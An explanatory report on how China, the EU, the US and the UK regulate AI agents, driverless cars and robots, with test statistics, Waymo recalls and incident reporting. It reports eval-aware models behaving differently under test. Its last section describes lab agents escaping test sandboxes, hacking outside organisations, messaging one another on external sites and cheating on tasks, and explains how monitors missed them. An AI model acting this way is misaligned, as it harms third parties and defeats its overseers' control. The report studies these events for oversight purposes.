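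A maker finishes an update before it may offer the result to anyone, most likely because the update is first run as a trial. The maker would install the new version on a limited number of phones, or on all of them with the new functions switched off. A trial would explain why the plan has to state the update's scale and its users. It would also let the experts judge what the agent did on real phones, which is better evidence than a description.

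Xinhua, People's Daily Online and the Shanghai Securities News mention no deadline for the assessment and no exception for urgent security fixes. The rule covers updates to the agent, so a fix to the phone's Bluetooth software can presumably go out as before, but a change that helps the agent resist a new prompt injection might have to wait for the assessment. The ministry has some experience regulating updates. It told makers of connected cars in 2021 to file their online software updates, set up a filing procedure in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2025.

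### The first five phones

The ministry had already licensed five phones with agents before it issued the notice.

| Phone | Companies | How the agent works | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nubia NaviX Ultra | Nubia, with ByteDance's Doubao assistant | An assistant that directly operates other companies' apps | Late August 2026 |
| Honor Magic 9 series (three models) | Honor | A framework built into Honor's own operating system | 29 September 2026 |
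| STEPX Neo | STEPX, a subsidiary of the model developer StepFun | A system built around a language model | 29 September 2026 |

The dates and descriptions come from Yicai Global. Science and Technology Daily dates the Nubia licence to 1 September, a difference of a few days at most, and reports that the phone had by then completed the whole process, from filing its AI model to licensing the device. A different authority, the Cyberspace Administration, handles the model filing. In July it published its first list of filed models that run on the device itself, according to TMTPost, a technology news site. A phone maker may therefore have to satisfy two authorities, one for the model and one for the phone.

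StepFun announced the STEPX Neo on 13 July, Securities Daily reported. The licence came 78 days later, and the phone was launched on 13 October, according to Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission. These dates show that approval didn't delay the phone for long, but not how long the review took, because StepFun may have applied well before or after the announcement.

The five licences don't show how strict the new tests are, because all five predate them. The phones will instead be an early trial of the rules on updates. They may also need different tests. An agent like Doubao's, which operates apps through their screens, can go wrong when an app's designer moves a button. STEPX has arranged connections with Alipay, Tencent, the travel company Ctrip and others, which should be more stable, but a laboratory would have to check what each connection lets the agent do.

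### Filing for agents without a phone

Chinese authorities are likely to extend assessment to agents that don't come with a device. A top Communist Party commission on cybersecurity has issued a national informatisation plan for the five years to 2030. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang University, described it in Legal Daily on 4 December 2026. The plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and human-like companion services, and for a risk assessment system in key sectors.

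In China, a filing requirement can be close to an approval requirement. Providers of public generative AI services already have to file with the Cyberspace Administration, and officials review their safety assessments before listing a service. If agents get the same treatment, the agent that books the Lyon trip would need clearance even if it were offered as a website. The plan sets a direction for officials but doesn't itself create that duty. It also leaves open who would have to file when a company builds an agent on someone else's model.

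Zhao Jingwu doubts that duties such as risk assessment and algorithm filing can cover everything that goes wrong later, such as users granting permissions carelessly or outsiders planting malicious text in pages that agents read. He wants legal duties to extend to deployers and users, according to how much control each has.

### Self-assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act does not require most agents to have a licence like China's. An agent that books travel needs no conformity assessment under the Act, because it isn't high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants will need one from December 2027, but its provider can carry out the assessment itself.

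In this procedure, which the Act calls internal control, the provider checks its quality management system and examines its own technical documentation against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. No official has to approve the system before it is sold. Outside bodies are mainly involved with biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that already need outside checks. A provider of a biometric system may assess itself only if it has followed the relevant European standards.

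Self-assessment works best when a precise standard specifies what to measure. A provider that follows an official European standard is also presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But most of these standards are still missing. Until they are available, the provider of a recruitment agent has to decide for itself how many applications to test the agent on, what counts as an error and how many errors are acceptable, so few providers are likely to fail their own assessments.

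The Act's rules on updates are more precise than the Chinese notice's. A provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Providers of systems that keep learning can describe changes in advance, and those changes don't trigger a new assessment. The provider of the recruitment agent could, for example, document that it will retrain the ranking each month and withdraw any version that does worse on a fixed set of tests. This arrangement is reasonable, but it gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

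The Cyber Resilience Act covers far more agents than the high-risk rules do. This 2024 EU law sets security requirements for almost all software and hardware that connects to a device or network, with exceptions for products such as cars and medical devices. Makers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and the main duties start on 11 December 2027. Makers must then assess security risks, protect the product against unauthorised access, and normally supply security updates for at least five years. Most makers may check their own products' compliance. For some "important" products, including operating systems, browsers and general-purpose smart-home assistants, an outside body must do this unless the maker follows a recognised standard or certification scheme.

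This law would cover an installed AI travel agent and any cloud software its maker developed to run it, but generally not a service that exists only as a website. The law deals with attackers, so an agent that buys a ticket for the wrong week without anyone's interference doesn't violate it.

The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, a rule that will be hard to apply to prompt injection. Nobody has a complete defense against it, so a strict reading would keep most agents that read web pages off the market. Makers will probably reply that a vulnerability counts only if attackers can use it in practice, and that narrow permissions prevent this. If regulators accept that argument, makers would have a strong reason to limit permissions, which point 8 of the Implementation Opinions does not give them.

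The Chinese and European rules would treat the same update quite differently.

| Update | Chinese device notice | EU AI Act, if the agent is high-risk | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security fix with no new functions | Expert assessment, if it updates the agent | No new assessment unless it affects compliance | Generally no new assessment |
| New underlying model | Expert assessment; new tests if the change is "major" | New assessment if unplanned and compliance changes | New assessment if it affects security compliance |
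| New power to make payments | Probably "major": report and test | New assessment if unplanned and it alters purpose or compliance | Probably a new assessment |

### Voluntary testing in the United States

Phones need official clearance in the United States too, because they contain radios. Federal Communications Commission rules require tests of how much a phone interferes with other equipment and how much radio energy its user absorbs. They don't cover what an agent on the phone does with the owner's money. Most other consumer goods need no federal approval, although makers must certify products that fall under a specific safety rule.

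For general-purpose models, the government has relied largely on agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST body that also runs the agent standards programme. Its staff can look for dangerous abilities and tell the company what they find, but the agreements give them no power to stop a release. California passed a law in September 2025 that required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and, when releasing a new model, a summary of their risk assessments, but didn't require them to get approval before release.

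Under voluntary testing, companies may show more to testers who can't punish them, and the testers can change their methods in a week instead of waiting years for a committee. But a company under commercial pressure can give the testers less time or stop inviting them. The agreements also do little about agents built on the powerful models they cover, such as one that a travel company builds and connects to its customers' payment cards.

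US medical device law handles updates better. A company that wants to sell software for reading heart scans can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes which changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. The same approach would suit agents well. A phone maker could get approval to replace its agent's AI model whenever the new one passes the agreed tests, but giving the agent a new permission to spend money would still need a separate review.

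### What 300 clean runs prove

The rule that 300 runs without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 1% comes from a short calculation. Suppose an agent fails with probability *p* each time, independently. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

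| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in a million bookings |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

An agent that passes may be much better than the bound, or even perfect, but a short test can't distinguish a perfect agent from a fairly bad one. An agent that makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 bookings has a 74% chance of getting through 300 runs without making one (0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74).

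Repeated attempts weaken the result further. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the provider can repeat the 300 runs 20 times and submit the best set, that chance rises to about 63%, although the agent hasn't improved. Laboratories therefore need to know about failed attempts, which is easier to arrange when they run the tests themselves than when the provider does.

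Making test runs independent and similar to real life is much harder than doing enough of them. At five minutes each, 100 test phones could complete 30,000 bookings in about 25 hours. But if a laboratory runs 25 scenarios 12 times each, it may learn little more from the 300 runs than it would from 25. If the agent always succeeds or always fails in a given scenario and passes all 25, the upper bound on the share of similar scenarios in which it would fail is about 11%, however often the laboratory repeats them.

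An agent may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. An AI model could do something similar without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but today's models are much more capable than the ones in that study, so testers should make their scenarios look as ordinary as possible and compare the results with what agents do after release.

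### When the tools, users or model change

Even a perfect laboratory test covers only one version of an agent, under the conditions tried, and agents rarely stay the same once they are on sale.

A new tool can make old behaviour dangerous. Suppose the Lyon agent sometimes copies too much from the mailbox into its working notes. This is harmless while its only other tool reads timetables. If the user then connects a tool for sending messages, the agent could send the passport number off the phone. Ten tools form 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh adds ten more that the original tests did not cover.

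A change of users can raise the failure rate with no change to the software. Imagine an agent that fails on 0.1% of simple trips and 5% of group trips with several stops. If 10% of the test cases are group trips, its overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

If the agent then becomes popular with tour organisers and half its bookings are group trips, the rate rises to 2.55%, more than four times as high. The laboratory's results don't apply at all once a user disables the agent's safeguards. Zhao Jingwu describes people who break a provider's limits on an agent because they want it to do more.

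Replacing an agent's model can invalidate earlier test results. Suppose a travel company's agent completes 300 test bookings without a failure, then the company switches to a cheaper model. The 300 clean runs put no upper bound on the new model's failure rate, though the company might not consider the switch a major change because the screens, tools and spending limits stay the same. If the new model fails on 2% of bookings, a million bookings would produce 20,000 failures, twice the upper bound the test gave for the old model.

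A new set of 300 runs would almost certainly expose the problem, since an agent that fails 2% of the time has only about a 0.2% chance of completing them all without a failure (0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002). With 100 test phones and five minutes per booking, the runs would take 15 minutes. It is hard to justify treating a new model as a minor update when a basic check takes so little time.

### Whether approval is worth the delay

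If agents need approval before sale, officials can catch an unsafe one while it is still on a few test phones. This matters more for agents than for many other goods, because a faulty agent can make the same mistake on a million phones on the day it comes out. Buyers also can't check whether an agent resists fraud. Approval gives officials leverage too, because a company that wants a licence by its launch date will answer questions within days but might spend years contesting a fine.

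Zhu Keli, founding director of a Chinese economic research institute, thinks the notice will slightly raise development and production costs at first but drive out shoddy and unsafe products over time. This is plausible if the tests measure safety well. If they mainly measure how well a company prepares documents, they could drive out small companies instead. If testing costs 3 million yuan per model, for example, a maker that sells 10 million phones pays 0.3 yuan per phone, while one that sells 50,000 pays 60 yuan. So far the Chinese system hasn't kept newcomers out, since STEPX got its first phone licensed on the same day as three of Honor's. But that was before the stricter rules, and StepFun is a well-known AI developer.

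The strongest objection concerns security fixes. Suppose attackers are using a flaw to rob 200 phone owners a day, and an expert assessment delays the repair by 20 days. The delay costs 4,000 people their money. Now suppose that one update in 50 has a serious fault that would harm 50,000 people, and that the experts catch half of these faults. On average the assessment then protects

1/50 × 50,000 × 1/2 = 500 people per update.

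With these invented numbers, assessing the security fix does far more harm than good. The two would be equal only if the assessment took two and a half days. When an update only adds a function, nobody is robbed during the 20-day wait, so the assessment protects 500 people and the only drawback is that users get the function later.

This suggests letting makers release security fixes quickly and having the fixes assessed afterwards. Companies would be tempted to label new functions as fixes to get them released faster. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this by requiring makers, where technically feasible, to deliver security updates separately from new functions. That is easy when the fix closes a hole in ordinary code, but much harder when the fix is a retrained model, because training an agent to ignore planted instructions may also change how it does unrelated tasks, such as booking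 trains. A regulator could still allow the retrained model's immediate release if it gets no new permissions, and require the maker to keep the previous version ready in case the new one is worse.

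## Agents that drive vehicles and operate machines

An agent driving a car can kill someone by mistake, whereas one that books the wrong train only costs the traveller money. Regulators of vehicles and machinery therefore limit where an autonomous product may work as well as what it may do. In November 2026, for example, California ordered the robotaxi company Waymo to take its driverless cars off the state's freeways, even though on city streets they crash much less often than human drivers.

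### Operating conditions, fallbacks and safety cases

A driverless car has a stated operational design domain, which is the set of places, roads, speeds and weather in which it is meant to work. Approval to drive on dry streets in Phoenix doesn't cover driving in snow in Boston. On the industry's scale of driving automation, a Level 4 car does all the driving within its domain and needs no human driver. A Level 3 car also drives itself, but a person must take over when the car alerts them.

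These limits only help if the car detects that it is about to go outside them. It then needs a fallback, a way to reach a state in which it is unlikely to hurt anyone, such as slowing down and pulling over. The right fallback depends on the surroundings, because a stop that is only a nuisance on a quiet street may cause a pile-up in the fast lane of a freeway. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, because the software hadn't detected that she was underneath.

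A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, aims to show that its cars pose no unreasonable risk. Its engineers break that claim down into hazards, set acceptance criteria for them and assess the evidence before a release. For closed freeway lanes, the argument might go like this:

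1. The car won't enter a closed lane at speed.
2. Waymo puts planned closures on the car's map before they start.
3. If the map is out of date, the car recognises the cones and signs.
4. If the car is unsure, it slows down and asks a remote worker for help.

Each step needs its own evidence, such as test drives past cones at night, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest step without redoing the whole analysis. But the company writing the argument wants it to succeed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed from the start that it was safe and missed the dangers that destroyed it.

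### Waymo's year on the freeway

California requires several permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to test with a safety driver, then to test without one, and then to deploy cars for the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately regulates passenger service. The two agencies don't always approve changes at the same time. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the DMV approved wider operating conditions for Waymo's service on 21 November 2025. The commission approved the passenger safety plan for those conditions almost nine months later, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

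Waymo also expanded in stages. On 12 November 2025, it began offering driverless freeway rides to some public riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). The California restriction took effect on 11 November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
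|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, Waymo cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction zones |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on 3,871 vehicles and begins to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes |
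| 9 November | Another three |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |
| 17 November | News outlets report that Waymo has paused freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

This account of events up to June comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale, but companies must report safety defects to it and recall the vehicles. According to Waymo, the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, or had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The June update was supposed to correct both faults and make the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone.

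Waymo's cars continued to enter construction zones after the fix. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. These were probably the three incidents of 9 November. Another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the repeated entries into active construction zones were "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had continued despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

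The order applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo can't run driverless tests on freeways either. The restriction stays until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo's cars may still use city streets because the DMV withdrew permission only for freeways, where the cars had gone wrong.

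California has no power over freeways in other states, but Waymo stopped using those too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin as the five areas with freeway service. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that this was the company's second halt of the year. Continuing in Phoenix would have been hard to defend, since the cars there run much the same software as those in San Francisco.

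California now also has a faster way to keep driverless cars away from emergencies. The state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary zones that the cars may not enter during an incident. Any car already inside must leave, and a company whose cars do not comply can have its permit restricted or suspended.

### Recalls that never reach a garage

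Waymo filed two safety recalls on 19 November, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). On 30 November, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall appeared to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

One recall concerns the closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those incidents and is keeping its cars off freeways while it works on a fix. The other concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall. An expert assessment before each update, like the one China now requires for phone agents,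 might have delayed that repair.

Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions as a temporary measure before. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company disclosed that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. This is a good way to handle a fault with no known fix yet, because keeping a car out of floods is much easier than teaching it to judge water depth.

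Fixes to the driving software itself have a worse record. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars sometimes stopped for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

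The filings suggest why such faults recur. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses, and in the construction zones the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Each aim is sensible, but the software balanced it badly against another. Engineers can change the balance, but the new balance may be wrong on roads where they haven't tested it.

### What 271 million miles can prove

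Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo, they were involved in 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same cities.

The method is simple in outline. Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that federal rules require, including crashes that were someone else's fault. It divides them by its mileage and does the same for human drivers, using police records and official traffic estimates. The results were 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for humans:

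271.3 × 3.77 ≈ 1,023 expected crashes

271.3 × 0.67 ≈ 182 actual crashes

That makes 841 fewer crashes, or 82%.

Much of the work is making the human crash rate comparable to Waymo's. Police receive no report of about 32% of injury crashes, while Waymo must report every injury that anyone alleges, so Waymo raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo also weights the human rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.

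Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data, and independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion using a different method. For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) read the written account of each driverless-car crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This let them leave out the trivial bumps that only a robotaxi company has to report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives the results by city.

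| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Serious enough to report to police |
| All cities | 82% lower | 68% lower |
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher, on few crashes |

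The gap in San Francisco is large partly because the studies counted different crashes in different years, and probably also because they used different human drivers for comparison. Teoh and colleagues used a wide urban area that includes Oakland, while Waymo gave more weight to the busy districts its cars serve. With Waymo's weighting, the human injury-crash rate is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's choice seems fairer, but reasonable choices about the comparison can change the result considerably.

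Some of Waymo's advantage also comes from having fewer people in its cars who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in their sample of reportable crashes. This can't explain most of the difference, because Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

Even 271 million miles is too short a distance to measure a death rate reliably. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so one would expect only about three deaths over that distance, and one or two more or fewer by chance would change the result greatly. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it is weak evidence about the safety of Waymo's latest update.

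Neither study covers freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them for a fair comparison, so the 82% figure doesn't show whether the DMV was right. Crash counts also leave out the near misses that worried the DMV. A drive through a work site counts as crash-free even if only luck kept the workers safe. The DMV had good reason not to wait for an injury, since there had been at least 11 incidents in six weeks, after a fix for the same problem.

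### Approval in the United Kingdom and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act sets a stricter standard than Waymo's comparison with average drivers. Ministers must write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Average drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so a car could be safer than average and still fall short of the UK standard. Waymo's cars would probably meet it on city streets. Even if careful drivers had half the average injury-crash rate, or about 1.9 per million miles, Waymo's rate would be some 65% lower.

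Under the Act, the government authorises a vehicle's self-driving features for particular places and circumstances. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives after it goes on sale, and a robotaxi service also needs a licensed operator. In a car that still needs someone in the driver's seat, that person can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but must take over when it signals them to. If they don't, the car must handle the situation safely on its own. Companies can commit a crime by hiding safety information from the authorities, which should make them more honest in their safety cases.

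Most of this isn't in operation yet. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it said it would allow small pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme in the same Act.

China's industry ministry approves each car model before sale, much as it does for phones. In December 2025 it conditionally approved the first two models with Level 3 automation, for trial use by designated companies. Changan's car may drive itself in heavy traffic at up to 50 km/h on certain roads in Chongqing, and BAIC's at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing. City governments regulate robotaxis, and usually let a company remove the safety driver only after supervised testing.

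| Rule | Covers | Check before use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's permits | Driverless cars | DMV, and a second agency for passenger services | In force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Self-driving road vehicles | Government authorisation | Passed in 2024; full system planned for late 2027 |
| China's automated driving pilot | Level 3 and 4 cars | Industry ministry and other authorities | First two models approved in December 2025 |
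| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots and other machines, but generally not road vehicles | The maker, or an outside body for some machines | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

### Robots and learning machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers factory arms, warehouse robots and robotic lawnmowers. Most makers may assess conformity themselves, but an outside body must be involved if a system with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning performs a safety function.

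If a warehouse robot uses a learning system to recognise people and stop for them, an outside body must check that system. The maker can avoid the outside check if the robot uses the learning system only to choose its route, and a separate laser scanner cuts the motor whenever anything comes within a metre. The rule therefore gives makers a reason to rely on a simple, predictable device to protect people, which is usually good engineering anyway. It's less clear whether the rule's term "self-evolving" includes a neural network that the maker trained and then froze before sale. If it doesn't, the rule would leave out many of the systems that people worry about.

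The Regulation also requires that a machine that learns stay within the limits set in its maker's risk assessment. A machine with a software-based safety system must record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year, twice the minimum for logs under the AI Act. Anyone who later changes a machine's hardware or software in a way that its maker didn't plan for and that creates a new danger takes on the maker's duties.

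Pressing the emergency stop button is one of the oldest ways to make a machine safe, but it doesn't work for humanoid robots. Cutting the power stops a factory arm, but it makes a two-legged robot fall over, perhaps onto a child. The robot needs a fallback that uses power, such as crouching or sitting down, and that works even when other parts have failed.

China is still writing most of its rules for these machines. Its standard for personal care robots, GB/T 36530, dates from 2018 and is only a recommendation. In early 2026 a standards committee under the industry ministry published a framework for humanoid robots that includes a section on safety and ethics. The framework mainly lists standards China intends to write, so a company selling a household humanoid can't yet test the robot against a complete set.

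### Which of these tools suit software agents

Permits granted in stages would also work well for software agents. An office agent could start by only reading mail, then draft replies, then send them with approval. It could send them without approval only after a good record at each earlier stage. A regulator could also withdraw a single permission. The DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let it keep driving on streets. Similarly, an authority could stop a faulty agent from making payments but let it keep searching for trains. Withdrawing a permission is easy when the provider runs the agent on its own servers, but much harder when users have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

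Safety cases should carry over too, particularly where the argument doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour. The Lyon agent's €700 card limit, for example, would be strong evidence that it can't overspend on the card.

Stopping a software agent halfway through a task can be worse than letting it finish, even though a stopped agent doesn't block a road. If the Lyon agent cancels one hotel and then halts before booking another, the traveller has nowhere to sleep. Like the humanoid, it needs a safe way to stop, so it should book the new room before cancelling the old one.

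Operating conditions are harder to transfer. They could work for the Lyon agent, whose provider can restrict it to a list of rail and hotel sites. An office agent works in an inbox, where the next message might be an invoice, a job application or a legal threat. The agent usually has to read a message to find out whether it may handle it, and by then any prompt injection in the text has already reached the model. Unlike the cones that gave Waymo's cars trouble, a prompt injection is meant to fool the system.

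Exposure is the hardest part to copy because office work has no unit like the mile. Suppose an agent makes 10 harmful mistakes in 1,000 tasks, and each task takes 50 actions. Its failure rate is 1% per task but only 0.02% per action, so the provider can make it look 50 times safer by reporting the second figure. A mile on an empty road isn't equal to a mile past a school either, but researchers can adjust for that because governments have counted crashes and traffic for decades. Nobody has similar records of how often human assistants send a confidential file to the wrong person. Regulators could start with narrow tasks that firms already audit, such as paying invoices, and compare an agent's wrong payments per 10,000 with those of the clerks who previously did the job.

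## Monitoring, incident reports, recalls and enforcement

Regulators can compare an agent's mistakes with a clerk's only if someone notices the agent's mistakes. In 2026, several leading AI companies learned that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, sometimes months earlier. Lawmakers had not written any law with such a case in mind, and officials in Brussels and Washington are still working out which of their powers apply.

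### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were testing how well their models could hack. In such a test, the agent attacks a target inside a sandbox, which is a closed-off set of computers. The agent usually lacks some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. The sandboxes in these tests were all less closed off than the testers believed.

The most serious case involved OpenAI's agents. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents in training got around their internet restrictions in May and began leaving messages for one another on an internal server. In July, agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. OpenAI concluded that the agents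 were mainly trying to cheat by finding answers elsewhere, and that they rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible. It reported no effect on its own customers' data.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. An outside evaluator, Irregular, supplied the test environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the worst case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

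Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a security test that Irregular ran. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the fictional company Gemini was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one, and mentions similar breaches involving Meta's models. Google said no damage resulted, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026).

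| Company | When | Outside parties | How it came to light | Company's public statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Hugging Face; an application hosted on Modal | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | Three organisations | Anthropic's review, which began on 23 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | Three companies | Irregular told the companies concerned in late July | 18 September |
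| OpenAI | Spring | A disused German-language wiki | Outside researchers | 5 September |
| OpenAI | May | RubyGems, a software registry | Outside researchers | September |

Google confirmed its incidents at least 110 days after they happened, and only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Agents used the German wiki as a message board for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI maintains that its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and public information, and it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit.

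The companies explain these events differently. OpenAI calls its case misalignment, meaning that the models acted against what their developer wanted. Google rejects that word for its own case, and Anthropic thinks its incidents were closer to an operational failure. Their view has some merit, since Claude and Gemini had reason to think the real systems were part of the exercise. But one of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7, carried on after recognising that its target was real. The distinction helps engineers decide whether to fix the model or the sandbox. It is a poor basis for deciding what to report, because the victim suffers the same break-in either way and the company would be choosing how to classify its own incident.

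### Finding the failure

Anthropic's six bad runs amount to about one in 23,500. Suppose reviewers had read a random 1% of the transcripts and would have recognised any break-in they saw. Their chance of coming across at least one of the six would have been

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06,

or 6%. For a 95% chance, they would have had to read about 39% of the transcripts, or some 55,000. Software therefore has to do most of the reading.

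OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and raises an alarm, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic because the engineers who made it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

An alarm is also useless if the person who receives it doesn't understand it. One OpenAI team noticed messages and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a failure of the same server in early July didn't know how significant those findings were. They closed one security hole, rebuilt the server and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the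 alarm is false. This will sometimes stop harmless work, but a needless pause does far less harm than a break-in.

Users do much of the monitoring of agents on sale, and they notice some failures much more easily than others. A traveller will complain about a ticket for the wrong week, but will probably never know if the agent has copied a passport scan to the wrong website. Even organisations with security staff can miss an intrusion, and neither of the two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had detected it. The EU's AI Act will require post-market monitoring for high-risk systems, but not for the Lyon agent.

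### What companies have to report

As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California began requiring them in January 2026, when its law on frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) took effect.

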